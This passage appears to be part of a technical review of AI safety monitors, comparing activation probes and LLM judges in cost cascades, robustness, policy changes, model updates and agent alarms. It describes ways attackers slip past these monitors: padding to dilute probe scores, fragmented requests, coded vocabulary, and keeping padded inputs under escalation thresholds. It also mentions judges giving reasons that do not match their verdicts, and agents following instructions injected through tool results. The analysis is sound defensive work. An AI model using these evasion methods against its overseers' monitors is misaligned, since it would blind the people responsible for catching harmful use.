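If the probe passes a share f of inputs to the judge, the average cost per input is

cost = cost of probe + f · cost of judge

If the first stage costs almost nothing, a cascade that sends a fraction f of inputs to the judge costs about f times as much as judging everything. In *StepShield* (2026), a study of monitors for AI agents, fixed text rules handled 74.2% of the agents' steps and the other 25.8% went to a GPT-4.1-mini judge, which cut the cost by 74.2% compared with judging every step.

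The formula assumes that the deferred inputs have average length. If the first stage mostly defers long inputs, the judge processes a share of the tokens larger than f.

Kramár and colleagues choose the two thresholds by starting with a system that sends every input to the judge. They then let the probe classify a growing share of inputs, working inward from both ends of its score range and labeling the lowest-scoring inputs harmless and the highest-scoring ones harmful. At each step they choose the end that adds the least error per judge call avoided. Error can fall at first because the probe gets some inputs right that the judge gets wrong.

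### The Gemini cascade

With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the cascade had a lower error rate than Flash alone (2.04%) or the rolling-attention probe alone (2.64%). These rates are averages over all the test sets, with the most weight on false alarms on ordinary traffic. Flash was a better second stage than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of cost, even though the researchers left out the cost of thinking tokens, an omission that favours Pro. The error rate rose when Flash received more inputs than it did in the best cascade.

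Kramár and colleagues report that this cascade defers 8% of inputs, and that a cascade of a probe and Flash beats Flash alone at roughly one fiftieth of the cost. These figures don't match if they describe the same system, because deferring 8% of inputs costs about one twelfth as much as judging them all, assuming the deferred inputs are of average length. According to an appendix, about 3% of queries fall between the thresholds, which would put the cost at about one thirty-third.

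The figures probably describe different points on one curve. A cascade that defers about 2% of prompts may beat Flash, while the one with the lowest error defers 8%. The deferred prompts could also be shorter than average, which would lower the cost because it is measured as the price of the API calls. The paper doesn't derive the one-fiftieth figure, so an operator would do better to plan for a twelvefold saving. The saving might be larger on real traffic, because the test data contain 17,108 jailbreaks alongside 33,132 short harmless prompts, and a probe should give uncertain scores less often when attacks are rare.

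The gain in accuracy is less certain than the saving. Kramár and colleagues chart 95% confidence intervals without listing the endpoints, and caution that the intervals of most cascades and single monitors overlap. They also plotted the curves by trying thresholds on the test data, which makes the best point look slightly better than it would on new data.

Their method for the cascade's interval is also rough. It treats the cascade's error as an average of the two monitors' errors, weighted by how many inputs each one handles. With 8% deferred, that gives 0.92 × 2.64 + 0.08 × 2.04 = 2.59%, which is worse than Flash alone. The average would be right if the probe deferred inputs at random, but a cascade does better because the probe defers the inputs it is most likely to get wrong. The interval's width is therefore only a guide.

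### Classifiers that share the model's layers

Anthropic had tested cascades a year earlier. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained several monitors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which were attempts to get information about biological weapons. The monitors included probes and a version of the monitored model with only its last layer retrained to classify.

The retrained layer detected attacks about as well as a separate model that costs a quarter as much as the monitored model. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers instead of one brought no clear improvement. The researchers could not publish their models' true costs, so they used illustrative figures of 4.25% of the monitored model's cost for the retrained layer and 0.1% for the EMA (moving-average) probe.

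The cascades used a fully retrained copy of the largest model as the second stage and a single threshold below which an input counted as harmless. With either the EMA probe or the retrained layer as the first stage, compute fell by more than a factor of ten with little loss of accuracy.

The retrained layer was generally the better first stage, but the EMA probe was better when the budget was below 5% of the large model's compute. The retrained layer alone uses 4.25%, so an operator with a 5% budget can send only 0.75% of inputs to the second stage, compared with 4.9% when using the EMA probe.

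Some cascades slightly outperformed the large model alone. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think the first stage screened out many harmless prompts that the large model would have flagged, and few harmful ones. However, they tested the cascades on a fixed set of attacks, and nobody had tried to fool the first stage. The human attacks in the test data came from people attacking other models with other defences.

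### Why does *Constitutional Classifiers++* check the whole exchange?

Anthropic's next study included such attackers. It began with an older system of two judges, one reading the user's prompt and the other only the model's answer. Attackers beat the first by breaking a request into scattered fragments, and the second by having the model answer in coded terms, such as calling chemicals food flavourings, which looks harmless without the prompt.

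Cunningham and colleagues replaced both judges with one that reads the prompt and then keeps checking the answer in that context as the model writes it. The model often reassembles a scattered request in its answer, and coded words are easier to recognise next to the instructions that define them. This judge used 50% more compute than the older pair.

Checking the exchange should also help against padding, because a harmful request may make up only 0.01% of a prompt, but a useful answer to it is often a long harmful passage at the end of the text. To hide that passage, an attacker would have to get the model to pad its answer as well.

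The researchers reduced compute by first running a judge about a third of the size, which passed roughly 10% of traffic to the larger judge. If the larger judge uses 1 unit of compute per input, the small one uses about 0.33 and the escalated inputs add 0.10, so the first stage accounts for more than three quarters of the total. The final system replaces the small judge with a linear probe on all layers, which escalates about 5.5% of traffic. This reduces compute from 0.43 to about 0.055 units per input, in line with the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues measured.

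For escalated exchanges, the final score combines both monitors:

final score = 0.55 · probe score + 0.45 · judge score

Both scores are the totals before the sigmoid. The researchers combined the probe with a judge because the two make different mistakes. On attacks collected from human testers, the probe and a judge ranked the attacks less similarly than two judges did, and together they missed fewer attacks than the two judges together.

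### Training a probe to wait for the harm

Labels that cover a whole exchange cause a problem for training a probe that checks an answer as the model writes it. If two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful, that paragraph appears once under each label, so ordinary training pushes the probe towards giving it a 0.5 probability of harm.

Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the penalty at each position by the probe's own score there. Let zₜ be the average score of the 16 tokens up to position t. The penalty for an exchange is

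penalty = Σ wₜ · cross-entropy(label, σ(zₜ)), where wₜ = e^(zₜ) / Σ e^(z)

Suppose a harmful exchange opens with 90 positions that score −3, followed by ten that score 3. The 90 low scores get about 2% of the weight, so the probe gets almost no penalty for scoring the opening as harmless. In a harmless exchange with the same scores, the ten high scores get about 98% of the weight, so the penalty is heavy. This weighting suits a monitor that can stop an answer as soon as one passage scores too high.

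Averaging and weighting each lowered the share of attacks that got through, and using both lowered it the most. The probe missed fewer attacks than the small judge and nearly matched the larger one, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. The researchers cut the test exchanges to 20,000 tokens, so these results show little about heavy padding.

### Cost, refusals and attacks found

Anthropic paid outside testers up to $35,000 to break the systems. The testers had eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

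| System | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Ordinary queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate judges for prompt and answer | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One judge for the exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small judge, then larger judge | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and judge | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large and clear. The refusal rate is slightly higher than the two-judge cascade's, but it is still only 0.050%, or one query in 2,000.

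The final system also had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but the counts are too small to show that it is more robust. At the two-judge cascade's rate, testers would find one vulnerability or none in 198,000 queries about half the time, and even at the oldest system's rate, this would happen 12% of the time. The rounds of testing also differed in the Claude model under attack, the rewards and some of the questions. Replacing the small judge with a probe seems to have saved most of the remaining compute without an obvious loss of robustness. In over 1,700 hours, no tester found a single method that got detailed answers to all eight questions.

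### When does a second monitor help?

A second stage improves accuracy only if it corrects errors made by the first. McKenzie and colleagues found that even a judge weaker than their probe could help. When they sent the judge the inputs whose probe scores were closest to the median and averaged the two scores, the combination did better than either monitor alone. With their strongest judge, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, the cascade saved money but was no more accurate than the judge alone.

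*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes one cascade of answer-quality judges that cut costs by 70% to 80% while losing less than two points of accuracy. But in another, the first stage was little better than chance and had to send at least 92% of items to the second to meet the accuracy target. Even with ideal thresholds, cascades there gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, because the second stage failed on the same items as the first.

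When the probe is uncertain, calling the judge therefore helps little if the judge is likely to be wrong too. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026) trains a second small probe on the same activations to predict how much the judge would improve the score, and calls the judge when the predicted gain is high. On four safety datasets, this beat calling the judge when the first probe was uncertain, across much of the budget range. The method can also guarantee, with a chosen probability, that either the cost or the error stays within a limit.

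### How padding gets past a cascade

The judge never sees an input that scores at or below the lower threshold. The cascade's recall is therefore limited by the probe:

recall ≤ 1 − share of harmful inputs with p(x) ≤ t₁

If padding pushes 88% of harmful inputs below t₁, the cascade catches at most 12% of them, however good the judge is, because the judge never sees the rest. The Gemini attention probe, when trained on short prompts, missed 88% of long attacks at a single threshold. A cascade could set t₁ lower so that fewer attacks fall below it. Lowering t₁ would help little with a mean probe, because padding moves its scores so close to those of harmless text that the cascade would have to send a large part of all long inputs to the judge.

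Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn in general terms that if an attacker makes the weak model certain a prompt is safe, the prompt never reaches the strong model. A cascade can therefore do worse on padded inputs than its judge would alone, even if it does better on ordinary ones. Flash alone caught 94% of the long attacks.

When the second stage averages the two scores, a probe score lowered by padding can still cause a missed attack. For example, a padded attack might just clear the escalation threshold with a probe score of −2, then get a confident 2 from the judge. With the weights from *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the final score is −0.2, so a system that flags scores above 0 misses the attack.

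### A first stage that withstands padding

The most direct remedy is a probe that looks for the highest-scoring short window. The rolling-attention probe missed 3.0% of the long Gemini attacks, so using it would raise the cascade's maximum recall from 12% to 97%. If Flash checked everything the probe passed on and caught its usual 94%, the cascade would catch about 91% of the attacks. Letting the probe flag the highest-scoring inputs by itself would catch some of the rest.

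More false alarms are also acceptable from a probe in this position than from one that works alone, because a false alarm triggers a judge call and doesn't block a user. But the 20-head MultiMax probe flagged 82% of harmless long prompts, and sending all of those to a judge would remove most of the saving on long prompts, which cost the most to judge.

The second probe in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* would need the same protection. It reads the same activations as the first, so if it also averages over the whole input, padding could cause the first probe to miss the harm and the second to miss that the input needs a judge.

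### Random audits

An operator can also send the judge a random sample of the inputs the probe clears. Auditing 1% of them catches few attacks directly, raising a recall of 12% to just under 13%. But if someone sends 100 padded attacks and the probe clears them all, there is a 63% chance that at least one reaches the judge, which may be enough to draw attention to the account.

Audits are more useful for detecting that the probe is failing. *Cut Classification Costs With a Model Cascade*, notes on a talk by Shreya Shankar, describes a related method for ordinary classification. The operator samples about 500 records, has the large model label them, and picks the cheapest threshold that meets an accuracy target.

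A sample of 500 long inputs is too small to measure how often the probe misses rare harm. If one long input in 1,000 is harmful and the probe misses 88% of those, the sample would contain an average of 0.44 missed attacks, and an operator would need about 10,000 inputs to find nine. Accuracy is also the wrong metric, since at that rate of harm a monitor that never flags anything would be 99.9% accurate. The operator could measure the miss rate with far fewer inputs by hiding known harmful requests in real long documents.

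Kramár and colleagues advise against choosing between cascade policies at random, because an attacker can resend a prompt until it gets the lenient policy. Audits avoid this problem because they only add checks to inputs the system would otherwise let through. But the judge must itself be robust to padding. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 55% of the long attacks, so an audit with that judge would find fewer than half of the probe's misses.

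### Routing by length

The third remedy is to skip the probe for long inputs and send them all to the judge. This gets expensive quickly because a few long inputs can contain most of the tokens. If 99% of inputs have 1,000 tokens and 1% have 900,000, the long ones contain 90% of all tokens. Judging only those would cost about 90% as much as judging everything, or more when the cost of attention is included.

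The cut-off also has to be below the length at which the probe starts to fail, or attackers will pad their requests to just under it. In the earlier example, 200 tokens of filler were enough to hide a 50-token passage from a mean probe. With a cut-off that low, the judge would read nearly all traffic.

Routing by length works better if the probe fails only on very long inputs, or if checking those inputs takes less compute. One way to reduce the compute is to give the judge only the text around the probe's highest-scoring windows. The judge would then read a few hundred tokens instead of 900,000, with little filler to dilute the harm. But it would lose the context that can make a suspicious passage harmless, and the excerpts would be useless if the probe had picked the wrong windows.

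## When is a probe the better tool, and when a judge?

Apart from price and padding, the choice between a probe and a judge depends on whether context determines what is harmful, how often the policy or the monitored model changes, and how quickly the operator needs an alarm. Some operators can't read the model's activations, so they have to use a judge.

### Legitimate work on dangerous topics

An analyst who wants a piece of malware explained and a criminal who wants it adapted may use much the same words. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tests whether probes can distinguish such requests, using 450 pairs that each contain a harmful request and a legitimate one on the same topic. Language models drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed them by hand. His main probes score a prompt by how far its activations lie along the direction from the average activations of harmless prompts to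 those of harmful ones. He fitted one probe for each of five models on 100 openly harmful requests and 100 everyday instructions, and set the thresholds to catch about 95% of openly harmful requests.

The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.996 when the harmless test prompts came from XSTest, but only 0.70 to 0.86 on the 70 pairs of the main test set. The table shows how the main probes and two alternatives performed on those pairs, using thresholds set on other data.

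| Probe | Harmful requests caught | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Main probes, 200 broad examples | 94% to 100% | 69% to 99% |
| Logistic regression and nonlinear classifiers, same examples | 20% to 67% | 0% to 21% |
| Covariance-based probes, 3,008 examples in 43 categories | 87% to 97% | 13% to 26% |

The main probes scored the harmful request higher in 83% to 93% of pairs. But one threshold has to work for all topics, and a legitimate question about a nerve agent may well score higher than a request for help with shoplifting. Even with thresholds chosen on other pairs from the same set, the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate was 23% to 33%.

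The main probes blocked at most 1.2% of XSTest prompts, so the problem did not show up on that benchmark. The first version of *The Entanglement Wall* (July 2026) reported an activation sensor that blocked 95.5% to 97.7% of attacks but also 59.6% to 68.4% of XSTest prompts. The revised paper reports a similar result for a sensor that reads the first tokens of the model's reply and has a threshold fixed at zero. The high false-alarm rate on XSTest therefore seems to come from that design, not from probes in general.

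Schwarz concludes that the probes respond to dangerous subject matter regardless of what the user wants to do with it. His results support this for probes trained on broad data, but the training data seems to be the main cause. Classifiers trained on the words of the same 200 examples did even worse on the matched pairs, with AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.57. When he trained probes on matched pairs instead, AUROC on new pairs from the main set rose to at least 0.98. The activations therefore contained the distinction, but the probes trained on broad examples had not learned to use it.

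Some of this improvement may come from wording. Word-based classifiers trained on the pairs reached an AUROC of 0.95, and activations added nothing measurable to a text classifier's predictions. Training on pairs can also cause new errors. In the July version of *The Entanglement Wall*, probes trained this way blocked 80% to 100% of XSTest prompts at a threshold that caught 95% of the harmful requests in the pairs.

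Two side results suggest that a good judge would do better than the probes, although the study did not include a judge among the methods it compared. Schwarz asked Qwen 2.5 32B which of the two requests in a pair was more harmful, and it was right in 98% of trials. The probe on the same model ranked 87% of the same 151 pairs correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol also checked the labels of all 450 pairs, one request at a time. It agreed with 97% of the harmful labels and 91% of the harmless ones, while the main probes blocked at least 46% of the legitimate requests in every test set. The judge had an advantage in this second comparison, because GPT-5.6 Sol is a much stronger model and its prompt contained the labelling rules.

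Neither a probe nor a judge can verify from a request whether the analyst is authorised to handle the malware. If the user's account records this, the service can add it to a judge's prompt. A probe would need training examples in which authorisation changes the label.

### Written rules and changes of policy

An operator can give a judge a new policy by rewriting its instructions, but the judge may not apply it. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 sets of cases, each combining two rules with two scenarios. For example, one rule might require a company to delete records within 90 days, and the other to keep them for at least 90 days. Deleting them after 400 days breaks the first rule and satisfies the second, and deleting them after 30 days does the reverse. Neither the rule nor the scenario predicts the answer by itself, so a monitor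 has to use both.

| Monitor | AUROC | Sets with all four cases right |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.50 | 6.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 0.50 to 0.52 | 0% to 0.5% |
| Latent Policy Guard | 0.535 | 1.0% |
| Probes trained on other compliance data | 0.50 to 0.54 | 0% to 3.5% |
| Best probe trained on these cases | 0.670 | 11.0% |
| Prompted judge, one-token answer | 0.507 | 0% |
| Same judge, reasoning first | 0.849 | 74.4% |

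Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard have fixed categories and never receive the rule. Latent Policy Guard and the prompted judge do receive it, but they barely beat guessing when they answered without reasoning first. Reasoning improved results considerably, although Sadhu and colleagues tested it on only 40 of the 200 sets. For a policy that changes often, these results favour a judge that reasons before answering more than a one-word judge or a probe.

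The operator still has to check the judge against human labels for each policy. *PROBE* (2026) tested a judge, not an activation probe, on detecting policy violations by AI agents. The judge flagged 159 of 207 cases. Only 18% of its flags were correct on one policy, and none were correct on another that the researchers rated as critical.

A probe usually needs new labels when the policy changes, but sometimes a few are enough. Sadhu and colleagues describe a probe that an operator can fit with ten labelled pairs, although it needs a new threshold for each subject area. The probe detected violations equally well when they deleted the rule from the input, so it was recognising scenarios that sounded like violations. In David and Fomin's tests, meaningless categories helped probes about as much as real ones, so adding the new policy to the monitored model's input is unlikely to replace new labels.

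### Updates to the monitored model

A judge reads text, so it should keep working when the operator updates the monitored model, unless the new model writes very differently. A probe may stop working after an update. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two small models, updated the models in up to twelve ways, and ran the old probes on the new activations.

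Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 2% of 840 tests. Fine-tuning with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights, lowered it that much in 43% of tests, and in 54% when the underlying model was also quantized. About one in seven fine-tuning tests ended with an AUROC below 0.70.

The damage also depended on what the probe detected. Across all updates, 57% of tests with personal-data probes showed a drop of at least 0.05, compared with 36% for harmfulness and 8% for refusal. AUROC again understated the loss at a strict threshold. For harmfulness probes, the median fall in AUROC was 0.024, but median recall at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 10 points.

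Fine-tuning had mostly moved the signal rather than erased it, and Duan could repair the probes without new labels. The method runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, and gives the mapped activations to the old probe. It repaired all 111 probes that needed it, though by a lenient criterion that counted recovering half the lost AUROC as a repair. The personal-data and harmfulness probes recovered almost completely. The operator has to keep the old model or its saved activations.

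Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found much less damage from larger changes. He trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a distilled model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its R1 reasoning model. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

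A calculation from the paper helps explain why. Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe prompts are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and their averages are d standard deviations apart. Then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the direction rotates by an angle θ and nothing else changes, the old probe keeps a share cos θ of the separation d. For the distilled Llama model, a newly trained probe had an AUROC of 0.930, which corresponds to a d of 2.09. A rotation of 35° leaves 82% of that, for an AUROC of 0.89. The old probe reached 0.897, close to this estimate.

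The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Tsatsos trained on XSTest, which Duan also used for the refusal probe, the probe least affected by updates. Tsatsos also chose the layer that worked best on the training data, while Duan tested six fixed layers. A probe may therefore still work after an update, but the operator has to test each one.

A probe's threshold may stop working well even if the probe still ranks unsafe prompts above safe ones. On the base models, the probes in Tsatsos's study flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful at their default thresholds, and on the distilled models they flagged 38% to 68%. Thresholds that caught 90% of unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of toxic prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, because those prompts scored lower.

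A provider can also replace the model behind a prompted judge, and the operator then has to retest the prompt and any threshold.

### Alarms during an agent's run

Probes have an advantage when an alarm has to stop an agent before it acts. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* found in one test that capturing one layer's activations added no measurable delay to a forward pass of about 26 milliseconds. A judge needs a separate call before each action.

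A probe with a high AUROC may still make a poor alarm. AUROC usually scores each check separately, but a false alarm on any one check can interrupt the whole task. At a 5% false-alarm rate per check, ten independent checks would interrupt about 40% of harmless tasks.

In an extreme example from the study, a probe predicted whether an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B would follow malicious instructions in the tool results it read. Each test case consisted of ten attempts at the same task. The probe had an AUROC of 0.922 over single attempts, but at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions at least once.

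For another probe, a threshold meant to give 10% false alarms gave 19%, which suggests that the test tasks differed from the tasks used to set the threshold. A text-based monitor that included predictions from a 14-billion-parameter language model did no better, so this failure is not a reason to prefer a judge. The monitor caught two of the 38 cases at the 5% threshold and had a 20% false-alarm rate at the 10% threshold.

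Choosing the monitor with the highest AUROC can even mean choosing the worse alarm. In a test of predicting refusals, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* compared an ordinary probe with one trained specifically for low false-alarm rates. At thresholds set for at most 10% false alarms, the results were:

| Probe | AUROC | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.934 | 78% | 8.7% |
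| Trained for low false-alarm rates | 0.918 | 81% | 6.7% |

This was an exploratory result, and a version trained for 5% false alarms did worse than the ordinary probe.

Setting a strict threshold also takes many harmless tasks. Suppose the operator uses the highest score among m harmless tasks as the threshold. The true false-alarm rate exceeds a limit α only if all m tasks happened to score below the level that a share α of harmless tasks exceeds. The chance of this is at most (1 − α)^m, so for 95% confidence the operator needs

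m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

This comes to 59 tasks for a 5% limit, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. The tasks have to be independent and similar to those the monitor will be used on. One of the study's four tests had only 23 harmless tasks for setting thresholds, so the monitors in that test raised no alarms. The same requirement applies to a judge that produces a score.

### Access to activations

Only someone who runs the model, or has its provider's cooperation, can use a probe on it. Sadhu and colleagues therefore see their probe as a tool for companies monitoring their own models, not for outside auditors. A customer who receives only text can run a small open model over it and train a probe on that model's activations. But this requires a second forward pass, and the customer still learns nothing about the internal state of the model that wrote the answer.

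*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* points out that activations are a fixed function of the model's input, so an ideal judge with the full input would do at least as well as any probe. Real judges are imperfect and often receive only part of the input. In the agent tests by Hollinsworth and colleagues, for example, the judges did not receive the system prompt that contained the secret task.

### Reasons a reviewer can read

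A linear probe's token scores can show a reviewer which passage triggered the flag, but not why. *GateWatch* (2026) builds probes with rules that people can read, using features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into parts that people can often name. Each probe combines about four features with three or four logic gates. Over 24 tasks, these probes averaged 80.5% accuracy, compared with 81.7% for a probe that uses all 16,000 or so features. The best ordinary activation probe was more accurate than either.

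A judge can write out its reasons, but they may not be what produced the verdict. Sadhu and colleagues found that Latent Policy Guard pointed to the applicable rule in 91% to 95% of cases, but changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases when they replaced that rule with one that allowed the behaviour. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which models based an answer on a hint but left it out of their written reasoning.

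Researchers can also study a judge's behaviour without examining its internals. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) summarises a harm-detection judge's verdicts as a short set of rules and checks the rules against individual cases. The rules matched the judge's behaviour closely, but participants in a user study struggled to understand them. They found the rules significantly more useful than a simpler method's explanations, although their understanding of the judge improved only marginally.

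A judge's stated reasons can still help a reviewer find what to check. If the judge quotes a line from a transcript, the reviewer can check whether the line is there and is harmful, whatever led the judge to quote it. To find out whether a stated reason affected the verdict, the operator can change the fact it refers to and run the judge again.

### A high-traffic chat service

A company that runs its own model has access to its activations. If it handles ten million short conversations a day, a probe is the only monitor it can cheaply run on all of them. But the probe should not block users by itself. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is legitimate work on a dangerous topic, which makes 10,000 a day. Of Schwarz's main probes, the one that blocked the fewest such requests still blocked 69% of them in the main test set, so the company would block 6,900 legitimate conversations a day. If it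 instead sends flagged conversations to a judge that wrongly blocks 9% of the legitimate ones, the number falls to about 600.

The company can reduce both figures by adding matched pairs from its own traffic to the probe's training data, as long as it also checks the new probe on other harmless prompts. Each time the model is fine-tuned, the company should test the probe, repair or retrain it if necessary, and reset the threshold. With this much traffic, it can easily find the 3,000 harmless conversations it needs to set a threshold for a 0.1% false alarm rate.

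### A buyer of a closed model

Suppose a software company builds an assistant for pharmacists on a closed model accessed through an API. If the API returns only text, the company has to use a judge. A judge also suits the task because the company can explain in its prompt that the users are verified pharmacists and that questions about lethal doses are part of their work. If traffic is modest, the company can afford to let the judge reason before each verdict.

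Before relying on the judge, the company should test whether the judge applies the policy. It can run each test conversation twice, once with the real policy and once with the deciding rule reversed. If the verdict stays the same, the judge is not applying the rule, even if its explanation is convincing. The company should repeat the test whenever it edits the policy or the provider updates the judge's model.

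### Review of long agent transcripts

A company that runs its own coding agents may want to stop harmful actions and also review finished runs. To stop harmful actions, it can use a probe to score every step without delaying the agent. If a run has 200 steps and the company accepts false alarms in 1% of harmless runs, the false-alarm rate per step can be only about 0.005%, assuming the steps are independent. Setting the threshold from the highest score in each of at least 299 harmless runs is safer because it doesn't assume anything about how the steps are related.

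A judge is usually the better tool for reviewing finished runs, because speed matters less and the reviewer needs to know what the agent did and whether it was part of the job. The judge should first extract quotes with their positions in the transcript and then assess them, so that the reviewer can check the assessment against the transcript. The company can also send the judge any run with a high probe score, even one below the alarm threshold.

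An outside auditor who receives only transcripts has to start with a judge. If the agent's model has open weights, the auditor can run the transcript through it and apply a probe to the activations, but needs the agent's complete input to recover the same activations, including the system prompt and any reasoning that the transcript leaves out.
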